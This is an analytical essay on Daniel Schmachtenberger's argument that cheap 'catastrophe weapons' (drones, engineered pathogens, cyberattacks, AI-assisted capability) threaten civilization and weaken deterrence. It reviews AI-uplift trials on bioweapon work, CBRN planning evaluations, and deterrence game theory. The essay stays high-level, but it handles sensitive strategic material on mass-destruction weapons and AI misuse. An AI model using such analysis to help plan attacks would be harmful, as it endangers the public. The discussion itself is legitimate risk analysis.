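# Catastrophe weapons: Daniel Schmachtenberger's argument about cheap, widely available means of mass destruction

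## What Schmachtenberger means by a catastrophe weapon

A catastrophe weapon is a technology that lets its holder do civilization-scale damage. The phrase comes from Daniel Schmachtenberger, a social philosopher who presents most of his ideas in long podcast conversations. It covers nuclear weapons and newer technologies such as engineered pathogens and armed drones. Schmachtenberger thinks humanity survived the early nuclear age partly because very few parties held the only weapon of this kind. He doesn't expect humanity to survive when many parties hold many such weapons, unless it stops organizing itself around competition.

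Schmachtenberger co-founded the Civilization Research Institute, a US nonprofit that works on preventing civilizational risks. Its aim, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, is a civilization that can handle very powerful technology while avoiding both catastrophe and dystopia. He also co-founded the Consilience Project, the institute's publication, which runs long unsigned articles on technology, war and public reasoning. According to The Consilience Project's *About the Project*, he works on its strategy, but the articles give the institute's views and team members may disagree with them. An article is therefore weak evidence of his own views, and a transcript of him speaking is much better.

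Two other terms do a lot of work in his argument. *Exponential technology* is technology whose power grows at a compounding rate because each generation helps to build the next, as when engineers use fast chips to design faster ones. Compounding matters here because of what it can do to prices. Suppose the cost of some capability halved every two years. After twenty years it would have fallen by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, and a billion-dollar state programme would have become a million-dollar project. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

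The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful digital products, defines the term more strictly in its notes to Your Undivided Attention's *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021), as technology that "exponentially makes better versions of itself". That definition fits AI well but fits drones poorly, because drones don't design other drones. Drones get cheaper because their chips, cameras and batteries get cheaper.

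*Rivalrous dynamics* means competition in which one party gets ahead at the expense of others, or of something they all share. Arms races and overfishing are examples, and both can happen without anyone involved wanting the result. Schmachtenberger described the competitors' reasoning in the summer of 2022 on *Homegrown Humans*, a podcast from Neurohacker Collective, a company he co-founded. In his account, each side thinks it has to make AI weapons because others are making them, and has to burn carbon because others are burning it.

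### Where the phrase comes from

The most detailed source is episode 191 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from 2021. When Fridman asks which catastrophic risks worry him most, Schmachtenberger says that civilizations have always been able to destroy each other, but only locally, so neighbouring empires survived when one fell. The atomic bomb, he says, was the first thing humans made that could wreck the whole planet's habitability. The situation was fairly simple at first: "two superpowers with one catastrophe weapon".

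Since then, more countries have acquired such weapons, eight or nine by his count, and there are more types of weapon. He names biological weapons and drones that can hit infrastructure, and adds that every new type of technology has set off an arms race. The newer weapons are also much easier to make. Uranium comes from only a few places, and enriching it and building intercontinental missiles are both hard, but a drone carrying a bomb requires none of that. Production is shrinking to a scale that non-state groups can manage. The spread of exponential technology therefore means, in his words, "decentralized catastrophe weapon capacity".

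Schmachtenberger counts a technology as a catastrophe weapon because of the damage it can do, whether or not it is cheap. His first example is the nuclear bomb, which he calls really hard to produce. He worries most about "decentralized" catastrophe weapons, which are cheap and simple enough for many states, small groups or individuals to get.

He used the longer phrase again on *Homegrown Humans*, while explaining why he trusts neither governments nor open markets with this kind of technology. After listing drones, cyberattacks, biotechnology and AI, he said, "The world doesn't make it through decentralized catastrophe weapons with no oversight." In his example, researchers with an ethics board and a secure laboratory work out how to edit a gene to treat cancer, and they publish the method. People with basic equipment and no ethics board can then use it for whatever they like. Nuclear weapons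 spread more slowly, he says, because people can't get the hardware from a published paper.

Schmachtenberger's wording varies elsewhere. On another podcast, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, he uses the ordinary phrase "weapons of mass destruction". The Center for Humane Technology's notes mention "non-state actors bearing other catastrophe weapons", but that is the Center's summary of him. The closest written version is "catastrophe level technology that is decentralized and unmonitorable", from Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors*, an undated outline on a website that collects his material.

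Schmachtenberger uses the phrase "catastrophe weapon" mainly in podcasts, and the institute's own publications express the idea in other terms. A Consilience Project article on propaganda uses "information weapons of mass destruction". The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024) gives drone swarms, hypersonic missiles and weapons in orbit as examples. The Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* (2025) comes closest to his podcast argument. It describes cheap drones that force a defender to fire very expensive missiles, and claims more generally that defensive technology can't keep pace with offensive technology.

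### Five test cases

Together, these passages imply some criteria, though none is a formal definition: how much damage the weapon can do, what money, materials and skill it takes, how easily anyone can detect it, and how many parties could hold it. In his account, detection includes both spotting a weapon before its use, which is what "unmonitorable" refers to, and working out afterwards who used it. The comparison below applies these criteria to five quite different technologies.

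| Technology | Damage | What it takes | Detection | Possible holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missile | Cities; in large numbers, a civilization | Huge budgets, uranium, enrichment, rocketry | Fairly easy | A handful of states |
| Engineered pathogen | Possibly global, because it spreads | A laboratory and trained biologists | Hard, since the equipment has ordinary uses | States, perhaps small groups |
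| Armed commercial drone | Local, unless the target makes it worse | Little money or skill | Hard before launch | Almost anyone |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | A region or country; more if failures cascade | Mostly skill | Hard, both before and after | States and capable groups |
| General AI model | None until someone uses it | Enormous sums to train, little to copy | Large data centres are visible, copies aren't | Few makers, many users |

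The missile is a catastrophe weapon but not a decentralized one. The pathogen best fits what Schmachtenberger fears because it reproduces and spreads on its own, so an attacker with a small budget doesn't need a large stockpile.

The drone is harder to classify because its damage depends on the target as well as the weapon. Schmachtenberger tells Fridman about a commercial drone that dropped a homemade thermite bomb on a Ukrainian munitions factory and did as much damage as a military incendiary. The bomb only provided the ignition, since the factory was already full of explosives. The damage from a cyberattack also depends on the target, and an attack on water pumps does very little to a town that can run them by hand.

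*Critical Factors* makes the more general point that fragile human and ecological systems lower the amount of energy it takes to start a collapse. That's a reasonable worry, but it oddly makes the definition of a catastrophe weapon depend on the weapon's surroundings. An unchanged drone could become a catastrophe weapon because the world around it had become more brittle. By the same reasoning, a crowbar is a catastrophe weapon when the man holding it is at the right valve of the right chemical plant.

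The AI model raises a different problem because it isn't itself a weapon. The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that even human-level assistance could let non-state actors acquire weapons of mass destruction, with biological, chemical and cyber weapons as the main concerns. Schmachtenberger's word "capacity" is broad enough to cover such assistance, but also a DNA synthesizer or a good university library. It is tidier to treat the model as something that lowers the skill needed for the other weapons in the table, and to call it a weapon only when it carries out the attack itself, for instance by breaking into a power grid's control system.

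### How much damage counts?

The term is vaguest about how much harm a weapon must be able to cause. Schmachtenberger begins his answer to Fridman with technology that could make the planet uninhabitable for humans. A few minutes later he includes drones that can hit infrastructure. Those levels of harm are very far apart, and he doesn't say where between them the threshold lies.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, uses a definition nearly as broad as Schmachtenberger's. It describes its subject as events that could "significantly harm or even destroy" civilization at the global scale. In a related argument about dangerous technologies, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets a numerical threshold of either 15 per cent of the world's population dying or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, the first of those means 1.2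 billion deaths. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might kill that many, but one armed drone won't, and neither will a blackout that engineers can fix in a week.

Whether decentralized catastrophe weapons exist yet also depends on the threshold. The Center for Humane Technology's notes refer to non-state actors with catastrophe weapons in the present tense. Zachary Kallenborn and a co-author, writing about terrorism as a threat to humanity's survival, find that several violent groups have shown an interest in existential harm but that their ambition has far exceeded their capability. Both can be right if the Center means weapons that cause a local disaster. The weapons Schmachtenberger fears most are still a prediction if the threshold is Bostrom's.

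The Consilience Project's article on propaganda broadens the category in another way. One of its examples of a small actor with large effects is a town in what is now North Macedonia that made a lot of money flooding the United States with disinformation. The harm there is to a society's ability to think together. If that counts, a catastrophe weapon doesn't have to do physical damage, and it becomes difficult to say what the term excludes.

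Schmachtenberger is also somewhat inconsistent about intent. A weapon needs someone who means harm, but he uses "catastrophe weapons" and "catastrophe tech" interchangeably, and on *Homegrown Humans* he worries about accidents as well as malice. Accidents and malice may look much alike to a regulator, but they are very different for deterrence, because the threat of retaliation doesn't stop a careless laboratory from leaking a virus.

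### Weapons of mass destruction and Bill Joy's older term

In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. The definition in US criminal law also includes ordinary bombs and grenades. Prosecutors charged Dzhokhar Tsarnaev with using a weapon of mass destruction after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, in which two pressure-cooker bombs killed three people.

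So the two classes overlap only partly. A single chemical shell is a weapon of mass destruction under both official definitions, but it couldn't end a civilization. A cyberattack that shut down a continent's electricity would be a strong candidate for Schmachtenberger's class, though neither definition includes cyberattacks by name. A drone carrying a grenade qualifies under the American definition, which sets no minimum for how many people the device could kill.

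Bill Joy's idea of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" is closer to Schmachtenberger's. Joy coined the term in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay for *Wired* about what genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might allow. He was then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but Joy feared that knowledge alone would be enough to cause mass destruction with the new technologies, and that self-replication would multiply the harm.

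Schmachtenberger's first example is the bomb, which Joy used as his contrast case. An armed drone fails both of Joy's tests, since it takes hardware and doesn't reproduce. Joy worried about people who know how to make things, but Schmachtenberger tells Fridman that an attacker may not need much knowledge. Someone can also buy commercial equipment, understand it just well enough to use it, and turn it to another purpose.

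The underlying fear was already common. In 2002, the White House warned of "catastrophic technologies in the hands of the embittered few". Gizmodo's *Could a Single Individual Really Destroy the World?* quotes this warning and the futurist Philippe van Nedervelde, who uses the term "Asymmetric Destructive Capability" for the trend of needing less and less to cause more destruction. Schmachtenberger adds that these weapons are tied to the way a whole civilization competes.

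### The argument in outline

Put together from the conversations, his reasoning runs like this:

1. Catastrophe weapons are getting cheaper and easier to make, so more parties can hold them.
2. Deterrence can't restrain that many holders. Mutually assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, suited two superpowers that could watch each other.
3. Rivalry keeps producing more of these weapons, because anyone who holds back risks losing to someone who doesn't.
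4. So a civilization that runs on rivalry will eventually destroy itself. Schmachtenberger's word for such a system is "self-terminating".

Schmachtenberger summarizes his argument in the title *Rivalrous dynamics, multiplied by exponential technology, self-terminate*. "Multiplied" is the important word, because he thinks the scale of the damage people could do changed in 1945, not how vicious they were. As he tells Fridman, people had always behaved in ways that would have wrecked the world, but their reach was limited.

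The fourth step doesn't strictly follow from the other three, because defences might improve as fast as the weapons do, or some authority might police the weapons well enough. Schmachtenberger's own sentence about what the world can't survive allows for the second possibility, since it ends with the words "with no oversight". He recognises this, but argues on *Homegrown Humans* that nobody could check a power strong enough to stop everyone from building such weapons.

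## Is mass destruction becoming cheaper and easier to obtain?

Schmachtenberger's first premise combines claims about cost, access and destructive power, which don't have to be true together. A weapon can get cheaper while small groups still lack the skill or organization to use it. It can also be cheap and common but far too weak to damage a civilization. A homemade drone that burns down a fuel depot supports the claims about cost and access, but it doesn't show that anyone can threaten a civilization this way.

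### Drones

Schmachtenberger described to Lex Fridman a strike with a commercial drone and a homemade thermite bomb. It sounds like the March 2017 fire at the Balakliia munitions depot in eastern Ukraine, which Ukrainian officials suspected a drone had started. A huge stock of ammunition burned, and about 20,000 people had to leave their homes. The fire is an excellent example of cheap destruction, but not of mass killing, since one person died.

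Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 is a stronger case. Its security service hid 117 small drones in trucks, had drivers take them close to the bases, and launched them at parked bombers. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft and did about $7 billion of damage, while US officials thought it hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. If each drone cost $1,000, which is a fair guess for the type, the total was less than $120,000. Even by the US count, the damage was worth far more than the drones. But a national intelligence service spent a year and a half preparing the operation, and the targets were large, fragile aircraft standing in the open. A small group could afford the drones but would struggle to carry out the same kind of operation.

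Drones may not soon be able to kill on the scale that the argument needs. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, a chapter on whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke define such a catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They think swarms of autonomous drones are unlikely to meet that threshold in the near future, even though it is far lower than Bostrom's 1.2 billion.

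Maas and colleagues base part of their reasoning on cost, starting from the physicist Anthony Aguirre's estimate that a tiny killer drone might cost $100. If half of the drones hit someone, causing 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones, costing $20 million. Aguirre doubles that to $40 million to cover delivery. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs an estimated $4.9 million, so $40 million would buy eight of them, but not the aircraft to drop them. Maas and colleagues conclude that drone swarms are uncompetitive with existing means of mass destruction, but not dramatically so.

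That comparison matters much less to a group that can't buy a B61 at any price than to a state choosing between weapons. For non-state groups, the chapter's better objections are that such an attack would be hard to scale up to the whole world and hard to prepare without anyone noticing.

The chapter's production figures are out of date. Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Ukraine alone said that it made 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024. By Aguirre's arithmetic, which assumes a 50 per cent success rate, that many killer drones would cause 1.1 million casualties. Ukraine's own count of Russian soldiers killed and wounded that year, by every kind of weapon, was about 430,000. Even if drones had caused all of those casualties, Ukraine would have built about five drones for each one. The comparison is rough,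 since many of the drones were for reconnaissance and soldiers, unlike a civilian crowd, have trenches and jammers. Still, a 50 per cent success rate looks far too high. Production is no longer much of a limit for a state at war, but the chapter's conclusion still holds because drones kill far fewer people than Aguirre assumed.

Drones may do more harm by damaging infrastructure than by killing people directly. *AI and Cheap Weapons* cites Russia's campaign against the Ukrainian power grid, in which a third of the grid went down in a week although only a fifth of the drones got through. Russia was also firing cruise missiles, so drones did not cause all the damage, and the Ukrainian state kept working. Maas and colleagues also consider attacks on nuclear power plants and shipping canals, but doubt that these would kill a million people. They see a much bigger danger in combining AI with nuclear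 weapons, because an error could start a war with weapons that are already powerful enough to kill that many.

### What AI adds, in Schmachtenberger's account

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), a conversation with Nate Hagens, who hosts a podcast about energy and the economy, Schmachtenberger argues that people who want to do terrible things are often in no state to be good technologists or to organize others. "We have been saved by this," he says. He worries that easier tools will take this protection away. Armies can at least try to control a weapon that only they use, but anyone can have a drone once drones are useful for civilian tasks such as filming weddings.

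AI goes further, in his view, because it improves every other technology. Having a nuclear weapon doesn't make its owner better at biology, but computation can help with drones, bioengineering, propaganda and the design of chips for the next AI, so he calls it "omni use" instead of dual use. A model that helps researchers to cure cancer can also make it cheaper to design a bioweapon, and developing it makes the capability easier for everyone else to obtain, whatever their purpose. He therefore describes AI mainly as an accelerant of all the other risks, though he treats a fully autonomous AI with its own goals as a separate risk.

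This is partly testable. If a lack of skill has kept people from building these weapons, beginners with a good AI model should get noticeably closer to building one than beginners without it. Nuclear weapons are a bad test because, as *AI and Cheap Weapons* notes, an attacker with free expertise would still have to pay the industrial cost of enriching uranium. Biological weapons are a better test because they depend much more on skill.

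### Biology

Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese doomsday cult, wanted to kill many people. It tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax, and failed with both. In 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, but the sarin was impure and killed 13 people. *AI and Cheap Weapons* attributes these results to the cult's poor understanding of its weapons. Its anthrax, for instance, was a vaccine strain. The essay claims that better technical help would have made the weapons many orders of magnitude deadlier.

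That probably overstates how much advice helps. In the interview *Kevin Esvelt on cults that want to kill everyone*, Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, says that an anthrax attack on a city is hard at every stage, and guesses that it might kill 100,000 people if the attackers did everything right. That is a tenth of the lower threshold. Only a pathogen that spreads by itself, such as a pandemic virus, would plausibly threaten a civilization.

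The best evidence on whether AI can supply the missing skill comes from a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody gave the participants instructions for the experiments. The tasks represented the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) finished the core tasks.

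The AI group still made somewhat more progress. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of its members succeeded than in the internet group, and 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold advantage, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

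Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as the largest and longest in-person trial in its field. Good answers from AI evidently didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, which surprised people who had looked only at test scores. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models.

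The trial also partly supports Schmachtenberger's argument. Five near-beginners completed the core tasks in two months with little more than a search engine. They were making a harmless virus in a fully stocked laboratory, whereas an attacker would have to arrange everything without attracting attention. But the barrier was still lower than many people assumed, even without AI.

Other researchers have tested written plans instead of laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts play assigned attackers and plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a pre-release AI model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some made a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had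 used AI. The model materially improved the radiological plans but not the biological ones. After its developers added safeguards, a retest found that the radiological improvement no longer passed the evaluation's threshold.

The attacks in those scenarios had to aim for at least 100 casualties. That's a sensible minimum for a study of terrorism, but it's a ten-thousandth of a million, so the radiological result is weak evidence about catastrophe weapons. Nobody carried out the plans, so even the experts were guessing about what would work.

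The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller test, in which 20 novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used an AI model called Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Beam's developers conclude that neither model gives novices material help. The low scores are reassuring, but a test with ten people per model and no group working without AI can't support such a firm conclusion.

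AI developers are more worried about people with some training. In the September 2026 system card (safety report) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It doesn't think the model can replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon, though "with some uncertainty". In June, Anthropic had already judged that the earlier Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, which reviewed the September judgement from outside, wants independent assessments and notes that the newest automated test for the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, dated from May.

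These judgements don't contradict the trials, because they concern newer models and more capable users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that lone attackers mainly gain information and still struggle with the physical work. Organized groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. The misuse Anthropic has caught fits this pattern. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, and Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that state-backed research groups were among the users. So far the people who gain most from AI already have laboratories. AI could therefore make a future organized, well-funded group like Aum Shinrikyo more dangerous,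 but it doesn't yet put such weapons within everyone's reach.

### Cyberattacks

AI has advanced faster in cybersecurity, where an attacker needs very little besides skill. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's safety framework. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that this means the model can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step.

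AI companies limit who can use abilities like these. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first, then to more people doing defensive work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, but organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

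These limits will last only as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and try to remove its safeguards. The best ones are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. If that gap holds, open-weight models with the abilities that OpenAI and Anthropic now reserve for approved users could be free to download during 2027.

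It's much less clear that a cyberattack could do civilization-scale damage. *AI and Cheap Weapons* predicts that attackers will have the advantage against critical systems that are old and badly maintained, and mentions power plants, communications and transport as possible targets. If several of these failed at once for a long time, a great many people could die. No cyberattack has come close to that, and the number of deaths would depend heavily on how quickly engineers could restore service.

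### The same technologies in defence

If AI helps with everything, it helps defenders too. A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can find it first for the people who maintain the software. Fixing the flaw everywhere is slow and boring work, because someone has to update a vast number of old machines, and attackers can use any that haven't been updated.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against. In the same interview, Esvelt proposes reading the genetic material in wastewater from aircraft toilets and looking for anything that is growing exponentially. Nobody would have to guess in advance what an attacker had made, since any virus that spreads becomes more common. Scientists know of only 200 or so viruses that infect humans, so experts could examine every new one by hand. This would provide early warning but not treatment, and Esvelt thinks that pandemics favour the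 attacker. Gounder also finds gaps in DNA screening, the checks meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material.

With drones, AI may help attackers more than defenders. Jamming works because most drones need a radio link or satellite navigation. *AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that jamming wouldn't stop drones that can steer themselves, so defenders would have to shoot them down one by one, which would cost more relative to what the attacker spends. The Civilization Research Institute's general claim that defence can't keep pace with offence therefore looks plausible for drones and pandemics, but unproven for cybersecurity.

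### A verdict on each technology

| Technology | Getting cheaper? | Within reach of small groups? | Civilization-scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Yes, dramatically | Yes for a single attack, no for a huge swarm | No, unless an attack sets off a nuclear war |
| Engineered pathogens | Probably, for people with some training | Not for novices so far; organized groups are closer | Yes, if the pathogen spreads by itself |
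| Cyberattacks | Yes, and quickly | Partly; a few companies hold the strongest abilities | Possible but unproven |
| Nuclear weapons | Not much | No | Yes, in large numbers |

None of these technologies gets a clear yes in all three columns, so the premise is a forecast, not a description of the present. Pathogens come closest, but the evidence about them is weakest for the most likely attackers, skilled teams with money, because the trials tested beginners. Schmachtenberger's argument would need only one of the four technologies to become cheap, accessible and catastrophic.

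## Why deterrence may fail when many parties hold such weapons

If one of these technologies becomes both cheap and catastrophic, governments could try to deter its use by threatening to retaliate, as they have with nuclear weapons. Schmachtenberger's second premise is that this threat stops working when many parties hold the weapon. He presents this premise to Lex Fridman mostly as a historical account.

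### The order that kept the superpowers from fighting

Schmachtenberger says that before 1945, neighbouring empires were almost always at war or preparing for one. The bomb created the possibility of a war that nobody could win, so the superpowers fought each other only through smaller countries. He attributes the lack of direct war between them to mutually assured destruction, international bodies such as the United Nations and the World Bank, and trade. Trading partners had more to gain from business than from war, and fast growth let each country get richer without taking what its neighbours had.

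Schmachtenberger calls this whole arrangement the "Bretton Woods" world, which stretches the name considerably. The 1944 Bretton Woods conference founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, a year before anyone had an atomic bomb. The notes to Your Undivided Attention use the label just as broadly. Schmachtenberger thinks this order is basically over, partly because catastrophe weapons have spread and partly because growth is running into ecological limits.

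Parts of it have weakened further since Schmachtenberger said this in 2021. The treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and governments increasingly use trade as a weapon, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the yearbook from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Whether deterrence itself has weakened depends on how deterrence works.

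### Mutually assured destruction as a two-player game

Suppose that countries A and B can each either wait or launch a nuclear strike. If both wait, each keeps what it has and scores 0. If either strikes and the other can still retaliate, both lose nearly everything and score −100. As long as one side waits, the other does better by waiting too, so both wait. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

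The result needs four conditions:

1. Each side knows who attacked it.
2. Each side can see roughly what weapons the other has.
3. Enough weapons survive a first strike for the victim to retaliate, and the attacker expects the victim to use them.
4. Each side has something it can't bear to lose.

The third condition drove much of the Cold War's spending. According to Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age*, US defence secretary Robert McNamara estimated in 1964 that 400 surviving weapons would be enough for deterrence, meaning they could destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. If A could instead destroy all of B's weapons at once, striking might score +10, and waiting would no longer be an equilibrium. B would know this and might strike first. The game theorist Thomas Schelling called this "the fear of being a poor second for not going first".

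The two-party game has a second equilibrium, in which both sides strike, so Schmachtenberger goes too far when he describes mutual restraint as stable and "forced". A country that is certain the missiles are already coming scores −100 whatever it does, so it gains nothing by holding back. This is why false alarms were so dangerous. Hudson Institute recounts that American or Soviet forces came close to launching several times because their warning systems had wrongly detected an attack.

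### Nine nuclear states

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n parties, so two parties make one pair, three make three, and the nine states that now have nuclear weapons make 36. Schmachtenberger says that with several parties it is hard to know whom to hit back: "who do I shoot? Do I shoot everybody?" He compares this to the three-body problem in physics, where no general formula predicts how three objects will move under each other's gravity.

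Counting all 36 pairs overstates the difficulty, since some pairs, such as Britain and France, aren't trying to deter each other. Acton, in *Technology Doctrine and the Risk of Nuclear War*, maps only the pairs in which one state deters another. Zagare (2023) argues that the case of a defender facing two challengers in independent disputes needs no new theory, because whatever deters the challenger that is harder to deter will also deter the other.

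The disputes often aren't independent, though. Acton warns that weapons bought to counter one rival can alarm another. Caitlin Talmadge describes one such chain in *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (Narang and Sagan, 2022), a collection on newer nuclear states. China improves its forces in response to the United States, and this worries India. India responds with weapons that also threaten Pakistan, which gives Pakistan a reason to build more.

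With nine known nuclear states, the third condition, the ability to retaliate after a first strike, is the hardest to meet. Narang and Sagan doubt that any pair except the United States and Russia clearly meets it. North Korea, for instance, may fear that an American first strike would destroy its small arsenal, which would tempt it to fire early in a crisis. The big powers face a similar problem. The Hudson Institute argues that if 400 surviving weapons deter one large rival, deterring two takes 800, because the first 400 may already be gone when the second rival moves. But if the United States doubled its arsenal, its rivals would probably respond.

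That calculation takes McNamara's figure of 400 rather too seriously, since most leaders would presumably find the loss of five cities unbearable. Astorino-Courtois (2021), in *Strategy and Planning for Diterrence and Triterrence*, a report for US Strategic Command, describes a newer theory that a modest but sufficient threat is stabilizing. She concludes that the basic logic of deterrence still holds when there is a third major power, but that planners then face four types of problem instead of one. In a war over Taiwan, for example, the United States might have to deter China and also keep Russia from joining in.

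More nuclear states could make everyone more careful. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that an attacker who can't tell which of several countries might retaliate has an extra reason not to attack. Talmadge adds that even the winner of a nuclear war could end up weaker than a country that stayed out. Suppose A, B and C have 25 weapons each, and A defeats B in a war that leaves A with ten and B with two. C still has 25, more than twice what the other two have together. If A is sensible, it will foresee this and not start the war. American planners had the same worry in the early 1970s, when they wanted an option to strike China during a war with the Soviet Union so that China wouldn't end up the strongest.

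But C might try to provoke a war between A and B, and A and B might build larger arsenals to keep some weapons in reserve for C. Talmadge expects these dangers to outweigh the extra caution. Cioffi-Revilla (2024) goes further in *Deterrence Among Three to Twelve Nuclear Powers* and argues that no level of armaments makes deterrence stable among three or more adversaries unless they form two alliances.

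### What the record shows

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though there were already six nuclear states by the 1970s. This record is weaker evidence against Schmachtenberger's argument than it seems. Talmadge points out that the smaller nuclear states mostly leaned towards one superpower or the other, so the Cold War was close to the two-alliance case that Cioffi-Revilla allows.

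The period since then is a better test, but it is short. North Korea became the ninth nuclear state when it tested a bomb in 2006. If the risk of nuclear war had been 14 per cent a year since then, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of twenty years without one. The record is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out even quite a high annual risk.

India and Pakistan have tested deterrence hardest. In 2019 India became the first nuclear state to bomb another's undisputed territory. In May 2025 it attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, though SIPRI notes that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Deterrence didn't prevent the fighting, but it may well have limited it.

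Statistical studies of pairs of states disagree on whether war is less likely when both have nuclear weapons. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that it was, and that war was more likely when only one state had them. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller, 2015) used different methods and found no significant reduction in war between nuclear states. Earlier work had implied that war between them was 2.7 million times less likely, an estimate that was suspect anyway because there have been so few pairs of nuclear states. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) found that pairs with nuclear weapons are more likely to fight indirectly, which fits Schmachtenberger's description of the Cold War.

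For nuclear states, then, Schmachtenberger's claim is reasonable if it means that deterrence gets harder and less predictable with more than two of them, but too strong if it means that deterrence can't work at all. His claim is much better supported for terrorists and anonymous attackers, who pose a separate problem.

### Attackers whom nobody can identify or punish

Deterrence can fail when the victim can't trace the attacker. Suppose an attack is worth 40 to the attacker and retaliation would do them 100 in harm. If the victim always finds the culprit, the attacker loses more than they gain. If the victim finds the culprit only 30 per cent of the time, the attacker's expected harm is 30, which is less than the attack is worth to them.

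*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that having several possible attackers makes deterrence harder. In its mathematical model, a defender sees an unreliable signal about who attacked and wants to punish only the guilty party. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects that attacker more and the others less. The others can then attack more safely, so they become more aggressive too. Wolitzky told MIT News that a country that always retaliates against Russia and China would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

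Defenders have misjudged who or what was behind an attack. In 1998 the US Defense Department blamed Iraq for break-ins to military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. During the 2018 Winter Olympics, according to American officials, Russian military intelligence disguised a cyberattack by using North Korean internet addresses. While the Stuxnet worm was wrecking Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Iranians spent more than a year blaming faulty parts, bad engineering or insider sabotage.

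Baliga and colleagues find that detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the newly detected ones are hard to attribute. But Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, show that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling its ability to retaliate, even when it can't be sure who attacked.

All of this research is about cyberattacks. An attack with a pathogen could be harder to deter, because the victims might not realize anyone had attacked them. In *Kevin Esvelt on cults that want to kill everyone*, Esvelt, a biologist, imagines a virus that spreads through the air but, like HIV, takes years to make people ill. By the time doctors noticed, almost everyone would have it.

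The fourth condition mostly fails for a group with no territory, because it has no capital city to threaten. A government can still threaten the group's members, money or sponsors, which deters people who want to live and keep a movement going, but not people who want to die or whose goal is the collapse of civilization. If the group has already released a pandemic virus, retaliation is also too late to stop it.

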